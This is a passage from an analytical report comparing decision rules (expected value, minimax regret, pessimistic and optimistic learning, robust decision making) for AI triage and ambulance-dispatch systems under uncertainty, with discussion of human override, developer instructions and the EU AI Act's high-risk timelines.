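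The planner combines the principles by weighting them, so its developers have to decide how much extra total risk to accept for a fairer distribution. A triage system could combine the added chance of survival with danger in the same way, but it would have to decide who gets an operation, which can't be divided among people in small amounts as risk on the road can.

### Whether these systems show confidence

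Only the Swedish ambulance tool from the first section, with its red and orange markings, shows users its confidence separately from the predicted risk. But that confidence is about which patient is at greater risk, not which would gain more from an earlier ambulance.

The software used in the Kenyan study can calculate a margin of error for each household's predicted gain, but Haushofer and colleagues ranked households by the best estimates alone. Athey and colleagues reported confidence intervals for the results of reminding different groups of students. Those intervals measure uncertainty about a policy, which is easier to estimate than uncertainty about one student.

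Some methods adjust an estimate for its uncertainty and then discard the uncertainty. A model that shrinks noisy predictions might give two patients the same added chance of 0.5, one based on thousands of similar cases and the other on very few, and the ranking would treat them as equal. The triage model for second sorting can classify people whose consciousness score is missing, as it was for about a third of the military patients. That is useful in an emergency, but a rescuer would also need to know that the result is based on less information.

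DecisionFlow's "confidence filter" removes any fact that scores below 0.3 in the triage cases. The score is the model's rating of how important a fact is to the decision, so the filter keeps important facts and removes trivial ones regardless of how certain they are. The vehicle planner represents uncertainty through the probability of a collision.

If one of these systems ranked casualties A and B, it would therefore usually give its operator only two numbers, 0.5 and 0.4. The operator would not know that A's true figure might be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, so they could not apply a confidence discount or see that a quick examination of A might be worth the time.

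## Which decision rule suits an AI system that is unsure of its estimates?

If an AI system makes many separate choices and its estimates are right on average, it should usually help whoever it estimates would gain the most. Uncertainty about how much one person would gain is then a reason to examine them sooner, and seldom a reason to make them wait. More cautious rules suit systems whose mistakes could affect many people before anyone notices.

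Suppose the software from the end of the previous section showed its operator ranges as well as best estimates. It estimated that surgery would add about 0.4 to casualty B's chance of survival and between 0.1 and 0.9 to casualty A's, with a best estimate of 0.5 for A. The software would still need a rule for ranking the casualties from these figures, and people would have to choose that rule before the disaster.

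Sometimes the rule makes no difference. The economist Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, notes that decision theorists agree on dominance, the principle that nobody should choose an option if another does at least as well in every possible case and better in some. If A's range ran from 0.45 to 0.9, A would gain more than B whatever the true values were, and every rule in the table below would choose A. Software can check for dominance first and alert the operator when the answer depends on the rule. With A's original range, the answer does depend on the rule, and Manski writes that in such cases we can call either choice reasonable but not optimal.

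### Five rules applied to A and B

| Rule | A | B | Choice | What it assumes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value | 0.5 | 0.4 | A | Best estimates are right on average | One error runs through all the estimates |
| Best worst case | 0.1 | 0.4 | B | Only the lowest plausible gain matters | An unlikely low figure decides everything |
| Minimax regret (lower is better) | 0.3 | 0.5 | A | The ranges contain the truth | A third patient can change the choice between A and B |
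| Cutoff that excludes anyone whose lowest plausible gain is under 0.2 | Excluded | 0.4 | B | A gain that might be so small is not worth pursuing for now | Help is free but nobody passes |
| Highest upper estimate (optimism) | 0.9 | 0.4 | A | Early results will guide later choices | The choice happens only once |

The cutoff and the worst-case rule both select B, but they lead to different decisions if another crew takes B away. The surgical team would then treat A under the worst-case rule but sit idle under the cutoff, even though A might gain 0.9. A system with a cutoff needs an instruction to drop it when there is spare capacity.

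Rules that use ranges also reward hospitals for misstating their uncertainty. If two hospitals send estimates to one dispatch system, ranking patients by their lowest plausible gain sends more ambulances to the hospital with the more overconfident model. Ranking them by their highest plausible gain rewards exaggerated uncertainty instead. Ranking by expected value removes both incentives, although a hospital can still inflate its best estimates. Developers can check whether the ranges are accurate only for groups of similar patients, because nobody can observe how much treatment helped any one person.

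### How minimax regret works

Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice one could have made knowing the truth. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) traces the idea of regret to a 1951 paper by Savage.

Write L for the lowest plausible gain and U for the highest. Helping A turns out worst if A gains as little as possible and B as much as possible, and helping B turns out worst in the opposite case. Manski gives the general formulas, which here become:

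- greatest regret from helping A = U(B) − L(A) = 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3
- greatest regret from helping B = U(A) − L(B) = 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5

The rule selects A. The worst-case rule depends only on how badly each choice could go, while minimax regret also includes the lives that could be lost through excessive caution.

With two patients, minimax regret compares the midpoints of their ranges and ignores the best estimates. If low values were more likely and the best estimate for A were 0.3, expected value would favor B, but minimax regret would still favor A. Ignoring the best estimate wastes information when a system can tell which part of a range is more likely, but is an advantage when it can't. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) calls minimax regret a reasonable choice in practice when it is hard to settle on starting probabilities.

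The rule has a stranger weakness. Suppose rescuers also find casualty C, who was trapped beside A for the same unknown length of time. If that time was short, surgery would add 0.9 to A's chance of survival and nothing to C's, because C would recover anyway. If it was long, surgery would add 0.1 to A's chance and 0.8 to C's. In either case, surgery would still add 0.4 to B's chance.

| Patient helped | Regret if the time was short | Regret if the time was long | Greatest regret |
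|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

Once C is found, the operation goes to B instead of A, although C does not get it and nothing about A or B has changed. A's family could fairly ask why C's presence made any difference. Maximizing expected value never reverses a choice in this way.

A service that makes many such choices can also split them between patients like A and patients like B. Manski shows that minimax regret gives B a share equal to the greatest regret from helping A, divided by the sum of the two greatest regrets. Here that is 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. In 1,000 choices where all patients like A have the same unknown gain, the service would help A 625 times and B 375 times. It would save about 212 people if the gain is 0.1 and 712 if it is 0.9, in either case about 188 fewer than the best it could have done. Always helping A could fall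 short by 300, and always helping B by 500. The drawback of splitting, as with the lotteries discussed earlier, is that similar people are treated differently.

Estimates from ordinary hospital care may not hold at a disaster site. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) applies minimax regret to cases where a trial may not describe the people a policy will affect. Under this rule, planners should follow the trial result if the possible mismatch is small compared with the trial's sampling error. If it is larger, they should randomize between treatments, favoring the one that did better, and if it is severe, they should ignore the trial. Planners still have to judge how large the mismatch could be.

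Medical researchers commonly keep an established treatment unless a trial shows a statistically significant difference in favor of a new one. This is also a confidence discount, though many people would not recognize it as one. Manski objects that the practice gives unequal weight to wrongly keeping the old treatment and wrongly adopting the new one, and ignores how much harm each mistake would do. In a trial, regret is the probability of choosing the wrong treatment multiplied by the loss if that happens. A 20% chance of a mistake that loses 0.05 of a life has a regret of 0.01, while a 5% chance of one that loses 0.5 has a regret of 0.025. An AI system that departs from current practice only when it is 95% sure could therefore avoid mistakes with low regret while risking ones with higher regret.

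### Robust decision making

Robust decision making is a method for planning under deep uncertainty. Planners run a proposed plan through many plausible models and look for conditions under which it misses a target. Then they change the plan and test it again. They want a plan that does acceptably well across the models, even if another plan would do better in the model they think most likely.

Suppose a rescue service expects 1,000 choices between patients like A and B and wants treatment to save at least 350 people. All patients like A have the same gain, which could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. Always helping A misses the target if that gain is below 0.35. Always helping B saves 400 people in every model. If patients like A always die without treatment, the earlier plan of helping A 20 times and then following the results saves at least about 385 people in every model, and about 900 if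 the gain is 0.9.

The planners now try to make that plan fail. Suppose A's gain is 0.9 during the first 20 cases, then drops to 0.1 because the only surgeon who can do the operation leaves. The service would keep helping A and save only about 116 people. If it reviewed its results after every further 100 cases, it would see the change, switch to B, and save about 380. The planners learn from this test where to add a review, which they would not have learned from a single expected-value calculation.

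Climate research offers a precedent for using several models at once. Several dozen groups run their own climate models, and nobody has found a reliable way to pick the best. Manski describes work with Sanstad and DeCanio that treated each credible model as possibly correct and compared policies by minimax regret, instead of averaging the models into one forecast. Triage planners could do the same with survival curves, testing a rule on both the estimates of the Sacco method's 11 experts and the death rates in military files.

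The method can miss a plan's flaws if its list of models is incomplete. Planners who never imagined the surgeon leaving would not have found the flaw, and Manski acknowledges that decision theory does not deal with "unknown unknowns", the possibilities nobody has listed. The target is also a value judgment. With a target of 390 instead of 350, the plan with reviews would fail and always helping B would pass. Testing takes far longer than a dispatcher has, so robust decision making is useful for choosing a rule in advance, which someone must still apply at the scene.

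### Pessimistic and optimistic learning

Machine learning researchers distinguish offline learning, in which a system learns only from past records, from learning that continues as the system acts. A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on what the system has recorded about a person. A pessimistic policy resembles the worst-case rule, but its low estimates come from data.

*Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits* (2022) explains the reasoning. Let V be the true average result of a policy and V̂ a deliberately low estimate that never exceeds V. The system chooses the policy with the highest V̂. The true result of that policy is at least as good as its own low estimate, which is at least as high as the low estimate for the best policy. It follows that

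V(best) − V(chosen) ≤ V(best) − V̂(best).

The loss from choosing the wrong policy can't exceed the amount by which the system underestimated the best one.

For A and B, the strength of this guarantee depends on A's true gain. If it is 0.1, helping B is the best policy, the low estimate for B is accurate, and the system loses nothing. If it is 0.9, the best policy is to help A, whose gain the system underestimates by 0.8. The guarantee then allows a loss of up to 0.8, and the actual loss is 0.5. Pessimism works well when past records cover the best policy thoroughly, but it offers little protection to people whom doctors have rarely tried to save.

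Pessimism is easiest to justify for a system that will not learn after its release. Developers may compare thousands of policies on the same records, and a policy that favors some rare kind of patient can look excellent because three such patients happened to live. Pessimism keeps the system from acting on that luck by using a low estimate of the policy's benefit. Shrinkage can do the same without penalizing uncertainty, but it needs a reliable average for similar patients. Pessimism makes more sense when there is no such average and the system will follow the same policy for years.

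Optimistic policies rank people by their highest plausible gain, so A comes first at 0.9. Suppose patients like A always die without treatment, and only three of the first 20 treated survive. A 95% range for the gain would then be about 0.03 to 0.38, which is entirely below B's 0.4, so the system would switch to B. If 18 had survived, it would have continued with A. Optimistic policies can therefore correct their own mistakes, unlike pessimistic policies or heavy confidence discounts.

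This advantage depends on many repeated choices and prompt results. The weekly calls to mothers in India, described in the previous section, meet both conditions, and a wasted call does little harm. Triage at a collapsed building meets neither condition. Someone with a unique injury would have the widest range of estimates and so would always come first under optimism. Other patients would have to wait, even though nothing learned from treating that person would help anyone else.

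Sharing one AI system among many hospitals strengthens the case for both optimism and caution, because pooled records bring results sooner but a mistake about A affects every hospital at once. If 50 hospitals share the system, one compromise is to use the optimistic rule in five and a cautious one in the other 45 until results arrive. A mistake would then do less damage, and the results from the five hospitals could still reveal it.

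### Safeguards from triage practice

An AI system will sometimes pass over someone it could have helped, whichever rule it uses. Disaster teams have long faced this problem, and several of their practices would suit software.

People whom the software ranks last should stay on the list, with a status that the team can see and change. But if two patients swapped places with every new pulse reading, an ambulance crew could waste time turning around. The software can prevent this by changing the order only when the difference in gain exceeds a margin such as 0.05, although it will then leave some small mistakes uncorrected. A caller who learns that trouble breathing brings help sooner may also report it falsely, which pushes back callers who answered honestly.

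The team also needs a timetable for checking again on people who are waiting. It has to cover examinations as well as calculations, because recalculating without new observations gives the same answer. Examinations can help more than any change of rule. If B's gain is 0.4, A's is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, and a quick examination would show which, the team could examine A first and then help whichever patient gains more. That raises the expected number of lives saved from 0.5 to 0.65. If both patients get worse during the examination, it is worthwhile only if the delay reduces the expected number of lives saved by less than 0.15.

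A named person should have the authority to overrule the software, much as the duty clinical director and colleagues decide whether British crews may use the expectant category. The usual worry is that this person will accept the software's answer without checking it, a tendency called automation bias. A supervisor with ten seconds per case has little choice but to agree, and may then be blamed for the software's mistake. Asking supervisors to record their own ranking before they see the software's would help, but it takes time.

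Overruling the software can also make things worse. In the Swedish dispatch trial, when the model's confidence was low, its first choice was about as accurate as dispatchers using the tool, and when its confidence was high, it was clearly more accurate. Dispatchers would probably have done somewhat better by following the model's first choice every time. A service should therefore track the outcomes of overruled cases and not assume that a human check improves decisions.

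Those who wait should still receive a minimum of care. At a disaster this means pain relief and an explanation, while an ambulance service might have a nurse call back everyone still waiting. If each call takes three minutes and 20 people are waiting, one round takes an hour of the nurse's time, which could delay care for someone in more urgent need. Managers may also find it easier to leave people waiting once a phone call counts as care. A service can guard against that by recording the call separately from the treatment the person needed.

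Records should also distinguish "cannot be helped" from "not known". Suppose doctors treated 40 of 100 patients like A, and 24 of those 40 lived. Nobody knows how many of the other 60 would have lived with treatment, as with the cardiac arrest patients discussed earlier, so the chance of survival with treatment lies somewhere between 24% and 84%. By Manski's formula for missing outcomes, the width of that range equals the share of patients whom doctors did not treat. If staff had marked those 60 people "cannot be helped", the software would report 24% with no range of uncertainty.

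Pooled records can narrow such ranges. In an example from Manski, three doctors' records put survival at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.5 to 1. If the doctors' patients are alike, the true figure must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. If the patients differ, this narrower range may be badly wrong. Staff can also misuse the label, since "not known" is the safest entry for anyone who fears blame. Requiring a short reason, such as "no scan available", would make that harder but would take a few more seconds per patient.

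### What developers tell their models

A hospital may build its system on a general-purpose language model whose developer has already written principles for how it should act. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" for deciding which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. When instructions are unclear, OpenAI expects a model acting on someone's behalf to fill in missing details while carefully controlling side effects in the real world.

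Suppose a hospital tells such a model to send the ambulance to whoever needs it most. That could mean the person in the most danger or the person whose chance of survival it would raise most. The Chain of Command helps if the hospital and a paramedic define "needs" differently. If neither defines it, the model has to choose, and different models may choose differently, as Yamin and colleagues found when they did not state how bad a missed emergency would be. Controlling side effects is also hard to apply to triage, because sending the only ambulance to B seriously affects A.

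General advice about caution can have unexpected results too. An instruction to weigh the probability of harm favors ranking patients by danger, while one to weigh counterfactual impact, the difference an action makes, favors ranking them by added chance of survival. If a developer also tells the model to accept a slightly worse expected outcome in exchange for less variance, the result for a single choice is the risk aversion described in the previous section, not a confidence discount. A patient either lives or dies, so the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the best estimate of the patient's chance of survival, however uncertain that estimate is.

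Suppose A's chance of survival is 0.05 without help and, on the best estimate, 0.55 with it, and that the two patients' outcomes are independent. Helping A then gives 1.05 expected survivors with a variance of about 0.50, while helping B gives 0.95 with a variance of about 0.14. The model might choose B for the lower variance even if the estimate for A were well established. The variance is lower mostly because B is very likely to live and A is very likely to die, and few developers would intend their system to prefer B for that reason. A hospital that wants its system to penalize uncertainty in its estimates should write that rule explicitly and test it on cases like these.

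### Emergency systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classes most software for emergency dispatch and triage as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists software that classifies emergency calls, sets priorities for sending ambulances, police or firefighters, or triages emergency patients. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), mistakes in these systems can threaten life and health, so the law requires safeguards to ensure that they are accurate, safe and free of discrimination. The classification applies whether the software ranks people by the danger they are in or by how much help would improve their chances, and it does not specify whether the software should maximize expected value or follow a more cautious rule.

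A system can still be high-risk when a person makes the final decision. In the draft, on which the European Commission invited comments until July 23, 2026, software that listens to queued calls and alerts staff to life-threatening ones is high-risk even though the call-taker sets the priority, but software that only transcribes calls and picks out keywords is not. The Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, also exempts a tool that shows a commander casualties' locations and body temperatures, because it presents these facts without evaluating them for triage. Software that displayed ranges for A and B without ranking them would probably not be exempt, since an estimate of what treatment would add is already an evaluation.

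Slower forms of allocation can also count as high-risk. The Commission's examples include software that local authorities use to share out limited home-care hours and software that ranks applicants for social housing by urgency.

As of December 2026, developers do not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, one of those standards, on quality management, had appeared by then and the rest were still in development. The dates now in force are:

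| System | When the high-risk requirements apply |
|---|---|
| Dispatch and triage software classed as high-risk under Annex III | December 2, 2027 |
| Triage software that is a medical device and meets the Act's conditions for regulated products | August 2, 2028 |
| Software already on the market or in use before its date above | Only after a significant change to its design |
| Such older software, if intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 at the latest |

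If a public ambulance service installs a dispatch tool covered by Annex III in November 2027, the exception for older software could let the tool run until August 2030 without meeting the requirements. A similar tool made for private ambulance companies and installed the same day might never have to meet them, as long as nobody significantly changes its design.
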